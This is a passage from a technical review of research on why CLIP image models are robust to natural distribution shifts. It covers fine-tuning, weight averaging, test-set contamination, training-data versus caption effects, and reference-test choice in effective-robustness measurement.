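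That conclusion fits the average over seven sets much better than it fits ImageNet-R. After fitting to all of ImageNet, CLIP still classifies 84.2% of ImageNet-R correctly, 46.5 points more than ResNet-101. If training on ImageNet's photographs were the main reason for ResNet-101's low score, training on them should have lowered CLIP's score more. But only CLIP's last layer was trained on them, so a fairer test has to retrain the encoder too.

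### Effective robustness disappears during fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a new dataset. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the new data. Their main models were ResNets that Google had trained on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million labelled images. They then fine-tuned these models on ImageNet.

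Effective robustness peaked partway through training and then declined. By the end, the model had none left on ImageNet-V2, even though its accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 had kept rising. It still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

CLIP's linear classifier behaves in the same way on ImageNet-V2. The baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted there has a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896 on the logit scale:

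| | ImageNet (%) | Baseline prediction for ImageNet-V2 (%) | Actual accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.2 | 64.2 | 70.1 | 5.9 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP | 85.4 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.1 |

The linear classifier is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but its ImageNet-V2 score is what one would expect from any ImageNet-trained model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

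Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT model without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. It had about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. JFT models learn from class labels and have no text encoder, so this result suggested that language might not be essential. Experiments in 2022 tested this directly.

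The pretrained models also had difficulty with different images than the standard models did. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. The best of the effectively robust JFT models got 10% of these right (237 images from 198 classes), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. The toy model of Recht and colleagues assumes that the same images are difficult for all models. The difference in difficulty breaks that assumption, so such models could well fall off the line.

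Experiments by Andreassen and colleagues didn't support forgetting as the explanation for the loss of effective robustness. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. Keeping the original class list didn't help either. Fine-tuning on the hardest examples gave more effective robustness but lower final accuracy.

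### Averaging the weights of two models

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple remedy that worked. They fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet as usual and then average each weight in the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight in the zero-shot model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model has the weights

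$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. They call the method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the images the model will meet. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than the original. These are their accuracies, in per cent, for the best CLIP model:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | V2 | Mean of the five shifted sets |
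|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Linear classifier only | 85.2 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning every weight adds only one point on ImageNet over the linear classifier and loses another 5.5 points on ImageNet-R. WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights, is slightly better than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and 10.2 points better on ImageNet. For a model with WiSE-FT's 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet, the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 77.7% on ImageNet-V2. WiSE-FT keeps about 1.8 points of effective robustness there, while ordinary fine-tuning keeps none.

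The full fine-tuning run is also the fairer test of OpenAI's exam analogy, because it trains the encoder on ImageNet too. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R falls to 79.8%, still 42.1 points above ResNet-101. A ResNet with 86% accuracy on ImageNet would presumably also outperform ResNet-101 on renditions, so some of this lead comes from higher overall accuracy. But most of CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R existed before fine-tuning and remained afterward.

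Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot model's weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The reason is easier to see when only the last layer has changed, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot classifier tends to have a larger margin between its first and second choices on shifted images, and the fine-tuned one tends to have a larger margin on ImageNet. When they disagree, the average usually follows the model with the larger margin, which tends to be the more accurate one on that kind of image.

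It is also hard to choose good settings for ordinary fine-tuning, because settings with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can differ much more on the shifted sets. For a smaller CLIP model, changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by a factor of ten changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 8 points.

Later methods have improved only slightly on WiSE-FT. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 77.6% on ImageNet-R zero-shot, 65.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.1% with WiSE-FT, so averaging doesn't always recover the whole loss. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes the same model using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal vectors using a few active features at a time. The resulting model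 reaches 82.9% on ImageNet, and its average on the shifted sets is 0.2 points above WiSE-FT's. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalizes complexity during fine-tuning. This did better than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and all five shifted sets, and it still helped when combined with weight averaging.

### What OpenAI's researchers claimed

Radford and colleagues argued that large-scale training on general data, combined with zero-shot and few-shot testing, encourages more robust systems and gives a more accurate picture of their performance. Their evidence for the second claim is good. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet score but did not improve its average score on the other datasets, so the zero-shot ImageNet score was more representative.

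Radford and colleagues wrote in an appendix that the gain on ImageNet-R likely reflects creative content in CLIP's training data. They also reported that CLIP gets only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST right, whereas people get 99.75%, and even a logistic regression on raw pixels does better than CLIP. When they searched the training data, they found almost no images resembling MNIST's digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on a dataset so varied that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they called a naive assumption.

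If CLIP fails on kinds of images missing from its training data, its success on renditions may depend on that data including renditions. However, MNIST is only one dataset, and reading digits is a different task from naming objects. The paper also acknowledges that the term "zero-shot" is slightly overstated, because the team repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP.

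The claim of robustness covers only natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, an attack cut the zero-shot ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 0.01%.

### The check for copied test images

With 400 million images from the web, CLIP's training data could easily contain some of the test images themselves. Radford and colleagues could have removed the copies before training, but they would have had to know every future test in advance. They measured the effect afterwards instead. For each of 35 datasets, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the matches by hand and chose a similarity threshold. Test images above the threshold went into an "Overlap" group and the rest into a "Clean" group. If $q$ is the share of test images in the Overlap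 group, copies inflate the overall accuracy by

$$\text{acc}_{\text{All}} - \text{acc}_{\text{Clean}} = q\,(\text{acc}_{\text{Overlap}} - \text{acc}_{\text{Clean}})$$

The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, including ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. The estimated inflation in accuracy was rarely above 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 0.6, on a dataset of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. A dataset for identifying the country where a photograph was taken had the most overlap, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of the copies in CLIP's training data often didn't mention the location, so training on them helped little.

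Given these numbers, copying is unlikely to explain CLIP's higher accuracy on ImageNet-R. Suppose CLIP got every copied rendition right and did no better than ResNet-101 on the others. About 82% of the test set would have to be copies for CLIP to reach 88.9% overall, so the check would have to have undercounted them by a huge factor.

Radford and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this analysis. They could not measure how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and the two groups can differ in difficulty. In Kinetics-700, a video dataset, many of the "copies" were just black frames between scenes, which made accuracy on the Overlap group about 20 points lower. Subtler differences of this kind could hide a real benefit from copying.

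Even a perfect detector would not have settled the dispute, because the check covers only *sample contamination*, meaning copies or near-copies of test images. A cartoon lighthouse counts as clean if the training data contains no near-copy of it, even if it contains thousands of other cartoon lighthouses. Those other lighthouses would be *domain contamination*, meaning training images in the same style as the test images. Domain contamination would help CLIP on both the Overlap and Clean groups, so its effect would largely cancel out when the two are compared. ObjectNet's clean result has the same limitation, since new photographs of cluttered rooms can resemble old ones.

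*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* argued in 2024 that data overlap might explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and the 2021 check could not rule this out. Measuring the effect of style would require two comparable models, one trained with renditions and one without, but OpenAI had not released CLIP's training images.

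## 2022: the gain comes from the training images, not from language

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference makes CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the training captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the kind of images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

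They ruled out dataset size by citing the earlier finding that networks trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line, and ran no new experiment. CLIP models trained on less data are better evidence, because they extend the comparison to datasets far larger than ImageNet. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) notes that the developers of an open version of CLIP found that their models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's, which trained on 400 million. The models trained on less data are less accurate, but their effective robustness matches what the trend for OpenAI's models predicts.

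### The same photographs with and without captions

Isolating the effect of language requires images with both class labels and real captions. ImageNet has the labels, but the standard 2012 release doesn't include the sources of its photographs. An earlier release from 2011 lists a web address for each of its 14 million images. Fang and colleagues kept the images from Flickr that belonged to the standard 1,000 classes, which left 642,147. They then used a duplicate detector to keep only photographs from the 2012 training set, and removed those with profane text.

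The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 ImageNet photographs, just over a third of the training set, each with the title, description and tags that its Flickr owner wrote. One photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The median caption is 17 words long, and 94% of the captions include the name of the photograph's class.

Fang and colleagues trained two kinds of model on these photographs. One was a small CLIP that learned from the captions. The other added an ordinary classification layer to the same image encoder and learned from the class labels. Since both used the same photographs and encoder, a difference in robustness would suggest an effect of the captions or the loss.

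With all the photographs, the classifier reaches 48.7% on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%, so the two have to be compared at equal ImageNet accuracy. Both kinds of model also trained on subsets, and some of the results happen to match closely (accuracies in per cent):

| Model | Share of the photographs | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, from captions | 60% | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
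| Classifier, from labels | 20% | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| CLIP with OpenAI's text encoder | 67% | 29.3 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Classifier, from labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

In the first pair, learning from captions helps only on ObjectNet. The second CLIP model uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, with its weights frozen. Even with this advantage, the model gains only 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 3.2 on ObjectNet over a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. These gains aren't zero, and differences between such weak models are bound to be small in percentage points. But in Fang and colleagues' plots, both kinds of model stay close to the line for ImageNet classifiers and far below the line for OpenAI's CLIP.

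The contrastive loss does not cause the caption-trained model's low ImageNet accuracy. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template such as "a photo of a payphone", the same training reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than the classifier. The resulting model was no more robust than the classifier, scoring 17.4% on ImageNet-R against 21.5%.

ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, so this experiment can't test whether language helps a model link images in different styles. For example, the word "lighthouse" in both captions might help a model link a cartoon of a lighthouse to a photograph of one, but this benefit would only show up in a dataset that includes cartoons.

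### Taking language out of a robust model

Fang and colleagues therefore also ran the reverse test, starting from image-text data on which CLIP does become robust and removing as much of the language as they could. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions.

Their replacement for CLIP has two stages. The first is SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give similar vectors to copies of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to copies of different pictures.

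The second stage trains an ordinary classifier on top, which requires labels. Fang and colleagues got them by searching each image's title and description for the name of an ImageNet class or one of its synonyms. An image whose text mentions a church and no other class gets the label "church". They threw out images that matched no class or more than one, which left about 1.7 million, or 11.4% of the dataset. These crude labels cover 953 of the 1,000 classes, with between one and 280,351 images per class. Training had to draw equally from all the classes and stop after a single pass, since further passes lowered the accuracy.

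| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average on the shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Image-only training, then matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model is slightly worse on both measures, as expected from its lower ImageNet accuracy. Interpolating between the classifiers trained on ImageNet-Captions gives an average of about 15% on four shifted sets for a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as this CLIP, and about 14% for one that matches the image-only model. Both YFCC models score about 4.5 points above these estimates for training on ImageNet photographs, or about 7 points above if the average also includes ImageNet-A. A network that never processes text can therefore get the same effective robustness as CLIP from the same images.

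Text still helped choose the labels, and it determined which 1.7 million images the second stage used. But matching words against a list is very different from learning a language encoder. Fang and colleagues describe the role of language as indirect. They say that captions let researchers train on varied web images without paying anyone to label them, and that this variety makes the model robust.

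### Prompts and the contrastive loss

The image-only model also uses no prompts, which suggests that prompts aren't needed for the gain. Fang and colleagues tested prompts separately by running a trained CLIP model with over a hundred prompting strategies. The strategies used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names surrounded by random words. They also varied in the source of the class names, the number of synonyms per class, and the number of templates, from 1 to 80.

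Some of these strategies raised effective robustness but greatly lowered accuracy. Miller and colleagues had pointed out that mixing random guesses into a model's predictions does the same, so Fang and colleagues used this as a control. They plotted the full curve of a CLIP model's results as the share of random guesses grows, and the results for the different prompts fell along it. A bad prompt therefore affects measured robustness in about the same way as random guessing.

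The remaining possible explanation is the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet with three image-only contrastive methods (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) and found little or no effective robustness in any of them. The small CLIP trained on ImageNet-Captions is further evidence against this explanation, since it uses CLIP's own loss. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had more effective robustness than the contrastive networks after training on the same ImageNet photographs, so the training images aren't the only factor, though they may be the largest. The masked autoencoders' effective robustness was still much less than CLIP's, and Fang and colleagues left its source as an open question.

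### Different sources help on different tests

If the images matter most, then CLIP models trained on different parts of the web should differ in robustness. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with the same type of image encoder, a ResNet-50, on six sources:

- YFCC, 15 million images from Flickr;
- LAION, a random 15 million from the public web dataset;
- Conceptual Captions, 12 million images with the alternative text that web pages supply for them;
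- RedCaps, 12 million from 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, mostly photographs;
- Shutterstock, 15 million stock images;
- WIT, 5 million images from Wikipedia.

Plotting accuracy on a shifted test set against accuracy on ImageNet gave a separate line for each source. The six lines were nearly the same on ImageNet-V2. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three sources on ImageNet-R. Shutterstock was the best source for ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not reliably beat sources with hardly any filtering.

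This makes it hard to think of robustness as a single quality that only some datasets provide. RedCaps, whose makers chose forums where people post photographs, does best on the test made up of photographs of household objects but is not among the leaders on renditions. Neither is YFCC, although its images came from Flickr, as did much of ImageNet-R. Each source may help on the tests whose images resemble its own. The results are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't count how many drawings or cluttered rooms each source contains. The captions also differ between sources, so this experiment, unlike the one with ImageNet-Captions, doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the text.

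When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines for the two sources, so mixing them did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture. As they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave a point on the mixture's line, so researchers can estimate the effect of adding a source without training a new model on the combined data.

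### Why mixing gives an intermediate result

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes. Images in one class scatter around a vector $\theta$ and images in the other around $-\theta$. The direction of $\theta$ stands for whatever distinguishes the classes in that dataset, and $\rho$ is the ratio of signal to noise. Training produces a linear classifier that points along the training data's $\theta$, apart from random error. If the reference test set has direction $\theta_1$ and ratio $\rho_1$, and the shifted set has $\theta_2$ and $\rho_2$, then

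$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

where $\cos(\theta_2,\theta)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The number of training images and the details of the training algorithm affect both accuracies by the same factor on this scale, so they cancel. They determine how far along the line a model gets, while the slope depends only on the training distribution and the two test sets. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, the classifier was independent of the shift, so the training data could not change the slope. Here it can.

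A model trained on two sources points along the weighted average of their directions, so its slope must lie between theirs. For example, if photographs have the direction 0° and drawings 60°, with equal noise, a source at 0° gives a slope of $\cos 60°/\cos 0° = 0.5$. A source at 30° is equally close to both test sets and gives a slope of 1. An equal mixture of the two sources points at 15° and gives a slope of $\cos 45°/\cos 15° \approx 0.73$. A model with 84% accuracy on photographs would then have 69% accuracy on drawings if trained on the first source, 77% if trained on the mixture and 84% if trained on the second source.

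Dilution here refers to the slope, not accuracy. A model trained on a larger mixture can still be more accurate on every test, because more data moves it further along its line.

The same theory suggests why filtering might help. LAION's makers used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard every pair whose image and text had a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, filtering with a more robust classifier moves the slope closer to that classifier's slope. It is less clear whether this happened with LAION, because they had no model trained on the unfiltered pairs for comparison.

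### When captions do help

Two groups have argued that captions matter more than these results suggest. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR under closely matched conditions, using the same images, the same encoder and the same alterations to the images. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its vectors for each of 12 other datasets, such as flowers, cars and textures, and averaged the accuracies:

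| Training images | SimCLR, images only (%) | CLIP, images and captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 |

COCO is a set of photographs with five captions each, written by paid workers who were told to describe the important parts of the scene. YFCC's captions come from Flickr users, who have no reason to describe what anyone can see in the picture, so they are much less useful in small numbers. When Santurkar and colleagues had a captioning model write new text for the 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP's average rose from 34.7% to 54.8%, and with five generated captions per image it reached 58.8%. Beyond a certain point, SimCLR hardly improved with more images, so adding images did not make up for the missing captions.

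This result is compatible with that of Fang and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Santurkar and colleagues measured how useful the vectors are by training a new classifier on labelled examples from every test dataset, and they didn't hold ImageNet accuracy fixed. Captions could therefore improve accuracy on every dataset while leaving effective robustness at zero. Santurkar and colleagues call their study complementary to the earlier one, but it does expose a weakness in the ImageNet-Captions test. Flickr captions started to help at around 500,000 images, and ImageNet-Captions has 463,622 images with Flickr text, so the test had little chance of detecting a benefit from language.

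Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) disagree with Fang and colleagues. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, they argue that the contrastive loss and detailed captions are also crucial, and they prove this for a simplified case.

Suppose most training pictures of cows have grass in the background. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary in shape and colour, so a classifier trained on labels finds the grass easier to use. Xue and colleagues represent each picture by two numbers, $z_{\text{core}}$ for the animal and $z_{\text{spu}}$ for the background. Both average $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other in the training data, but the background says nothing about the class in the test data. The animal varies with variance $\sigma^2$ and the background hardly varies. For linear encoders and a linearised version of the contrastive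 loss, the similarity between a picture and the prompt for class $y$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) is roughly

$$y\left[(1+\pi^2\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + z_{\text{spu}}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a caption describes the individual animal and not just its kind. Contrastive training has to match each caption to its own picture, even among other pictures of cows, so features that vary from cow to cow get more weight when the captions mention them. With $\sigma = 1$ and fully detailed captions, the cow counts twice as much as the grass, and the model gets at least 81% of the test data right. The best possible model gets about 85%, and label-trained classifiers get at most 67%. If the captions only ever say "cow", then $\pi = 0$, the cow and the grass count equally, and the model is at chance on pictures where they disagree.

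A second mechanism is that captions can mention objects outside the image's labelled class. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier trained on labels can't tell the tree from the greenness. But a picture labelled "wolf" may have a bare tree in the background, and a caption that mentions the tree lets the model separate trees from greenness.

The proof shows that language can add robustness, but the experiments on real images are weaker support for the claim that language explains CLIP's robustness. For the main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of CLIP encoders that OpenAI had already trained on its 400 million pairs, so the varied web images had already affected both versions. The caption-trained version also started with a text encoder that matched the image encoder, while the label-trained version had to learn its classifier from scratch.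 The reference test set was COCO or part of Conceptual Captions, and ImageNet was one of the shifted sets, so "robust" here doesn't mean above the ImageNet line. The caption-trained models were less accurate than the label-trained ones on the reference set and about as accurate on the shifted sets, which counts as effective robustness but isn't better performance.

Their other experiments are harder to dismiss. Robustness fell when they replaced the captions with bare labels, as the theory predicts. It also fell when they changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted pictures of the same class, and for that test they trained the encoders from scratch.

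Researchers disagree about how far the 2022 result extends. Fang and colleagues showed that Flickr captions add little to the robustness of models trained on the same images, and that a model can match CLIP's robustness without them. They didn't test detailed captions, and Xue and colleagues didn't test such captions on a large, varied set of images with ImageNet as the reference. Language isn't necessary for the robustness CLIP gets from YFCC, but better captions might still add some.

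### What "the data" leaves open

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared the image encoders of robust and non-robust models to see what the robust ones learn from their training images. Most of the robust zero-shot models had what they call outlier features, a few numbers in the image vector that are far larger than the rest. They found none in supervised ImageNet models or in the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. But CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet also lacked them and still kept some robustness, so outlier features seem to be more a sign of robustness than a cause of it.

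Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many distinct concepts, such as objects and textures, each encoder represents. The count was high both in robust CLIP models and in the non-robust ones trained on ImageNet-Captions. So captions seem to change what a network represents without making it more robust.

It is also unclear which of the images produce the gain. ImageNet and YFCC differ in their backgrounds, viewpoints, range of subjects and share of drawings, and Fang and colleagues swapped one whole dataset for the other, so all of these changed at once. A high score on ImageNet-R could come from the general variety of the web images or just from the renditions among them. In 2022 nobody had tested this by removing only the renditions from a web dataset and retraining.

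## 2023: the choice of reference test can reverse the ranking

Studies of CLIP up to 2022 mostly compared models at equal ImageNet accuracy. Supervised ImageNet models, unlike zero-shot CLIP models, have trained on photographs like the ones in that test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) replaced ImageNet with a reference test set that matched the CLIP models' training data, and the ranking on ImageNet-V2 reversed.

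### The same models against two reference tests

They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the same Flickr images and captions that Fang and colleagues had used. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet, and then against accuracy on a test set made from YFCC images. In both plots, each group of models followed its own straight line on the logit scale.

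With ImageNet as the reference test, the line for the YFCC models was higher except at extremely low accuracies, so the web-trained models looked more robust, as they usually do. With the YFCC test as the reference, the line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher, so they looked more robust instead. Both plots used the same models and the same ImageNet-V2 scores.

The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test. Models trained on ImageNet looked more robust than models trained on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the reference, and less robust when ImageNet was. Miller and colleagues had already seen ImageNet networks deviate from the CIFAR-10 line, but they had only used CIFAR-10 as the reference. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both have proper class labels, and neither consists of captioned web images, so the reversal isn't peculiar to CLIP or to the rough labels on the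 YFCC test.

### Why a mismatch looks like robustness

Training on data that matches a test raises a model's score on that test more than its scores on others. For example, fitting CLIP's last layer to ImageNet's photographs added 9.2 points on ImageNet but did not raise average accuracy on the shifted sets. Without that training, a model's ImageNet score is low for its overall ability, so the baseline predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted set. The model then looks robust because it beats that prediction.

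Suppose two models each score 40% on a shifted test. Model A was trained on ImageNet and scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on the YFCC test. Model B was trained on YFCC and scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on the YFCC test. An ImageNet-trained model that scores 40% on ImageNet might score only 23% on the shifted test, so B has an effective robustness of 17 points relative to ImageNet-trained models. If the YFCC test is the reference and YFCC-trained models supply the baseline, then by the same reasoning A has an effective robustness of 17 points.

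Shi and colleagues propose to hold both accuracies fixed. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on one reference test and $y$ its accuracy on the other, the predicted accuracy on the shifted set is

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

This formula adds one term to the single-reference formula, so on the logit scale it describes a plane instead of a line. Ordinary least squares estimates $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$. In the example above, $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.4$ predict 40% for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

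A little algebra shows when the ranking should reverse. Write $u$ for $\text{logit}(x)$ and $v$ for $\text{logit}(y)$, where $x$ is ImageNet accuracy and $y$ is YFCC accuracy. Suppose matched training puts $v$ a distance $d$ below $u$ for ImageNet models and $d$ above $u$ for YFCC models, and that every model lies exactly on the plane. Plotted against $u$, the two groups then follow the lines

$$(w_x+w_y)\,u + b - w_y d \quad\text{(ImageNet models)}$$

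$$(w_x+w_y)\,u + b + w_y d \quad\text{(YFCC models)}$$

so the YFCC models appear better by $2w_y d$. Plotted against $v$, the ImageNet models appear better by $2w_x d$. The ranking reverses if both weights are positive. If $w_x$ is close to zero, the YFCC models' lead disappears when YFCC is the reference, but the ImageNet models don't gain one.

ImageNet-R seems to be a case of this kind. The YFCC models did better on it when ImageNet was the reference, but the two groups had similar accuracy when YFCC was the reference. By the same algebra, once a model's YFCC accuracy is known, its ImageNet accuracy adds little to the prediction of its ImageNet-R accuracy. It adds a good deal to the prediction for ImageNet-V2, which copies ImageNet's collection procedure.

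### Making a reference test out of captions

YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labelled the images by matching their text against ImageNet's class names, much as Fang and colleagues had done. They used each image's tags for YFCC and the whole caption for LAION, which has no tags. They then set aside 50 images from every class with at least 100 labelled images, which gave a YFCC test of 22,550 images in 451 classes and a LAION test of 20,400 images in 408 classes. The LAION images came from a random sample of 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, and they excluded the test images when training models on this sample.

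Nobody checked these labels by hand, so a picture of a Jaguar car could be labelled as the animal. Such errors would lower every model's score, but perhaps not equally, since a model trained on LAION captions has learned how those captions use words. Shi and colleagues accept that human labelling would give a better test, but argue that the automatic labels already produce reasonable results.

### Filling in the plane

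Fitting a plane requires many models with different combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained ResNets and CLIP models on random subsets of 5% to 50% of each dataset, which gave weaker and stronger models of each kind. They also trained models on mixtures, such as a quarter of one dataset with three quarters of the other. The comparison with LAION used 37 ImageNet models, 14 LAION models and 56 mixed ones.

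A good fit to the pure models alone would be weak evidence for the plane. If each pure group follows a line and the two lines are roughly parallel, some plane will always pass close to both, whatever the reason for the distance between them. The mixed models provide a stronger test because they could have fallen far from that plane. Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit and predicted their accuracies. For mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, the average error was 1.56 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 1.19 when the fit included them, and 2.91 points on ObjectNet, compared with 1.47. So the plane does predict models that were not used to fit it, though more accurately on ImageNet-R than on ObjectNet.

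### LAION models on ImageNet-R

The table gives the results for ImageNet and LAION. The single-reference columns use ImageNet accuracy alone.

| Shifted test | $R^2$, one reference | $R^2$, two references | LAION models, one reference (points) | LAION models, two references (points) | ImageNet models, one reference (points) | ImageNet models, two references (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
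| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 | −1.21 | +0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 | −9.45 | −0.54 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 | −7.63 | −0.72 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 | −1.90 | +1.14 |

ImageNet accuracy alone explains about a fifth of the variation in the models' ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding LAION accuracy makes the fit nearly perfect and reduces the mean error from 9.23 points to 1.32. An extra term can never lower $R^2$ on the models used in the fit, but with 107 models, one extra term would not raise it this much by chance.

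The LAION models' effective robustness of 9.48 points looks small beside the differences in earlier studies, partly because Shi and colleagues fitted the baseline differently. Taori and colleagues had fitted it to standard ImageNet models, so those models had an effective robustness of about zero. Shi and colleagues fitted it to all the models together, so the line runs between the two groups and the ImageNet models are 9.45 points below it. The average distance between the groups is about 19 points with one reference test and about 0.1 with two.

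The correction is much larger on the two tests made of depictions than on the two made of photographs, and much larger for LAION than for YFCC. In the comparison with YFCC, ImageNet accuracy alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.879 on ImageNet-R, and the YFCC models' effective robustness there falls from 3.44 points to 1.07. This matches the finding by Nguyen and colleagues a year earlier that LAION was among the best sources for ImageNet-R and YFCC was not.

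The same correction appears in the CIFAR-10 results, which involve no web captions. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models' effective robustness falls from 3.91 points to 0.56.

### Models that stay above the plane

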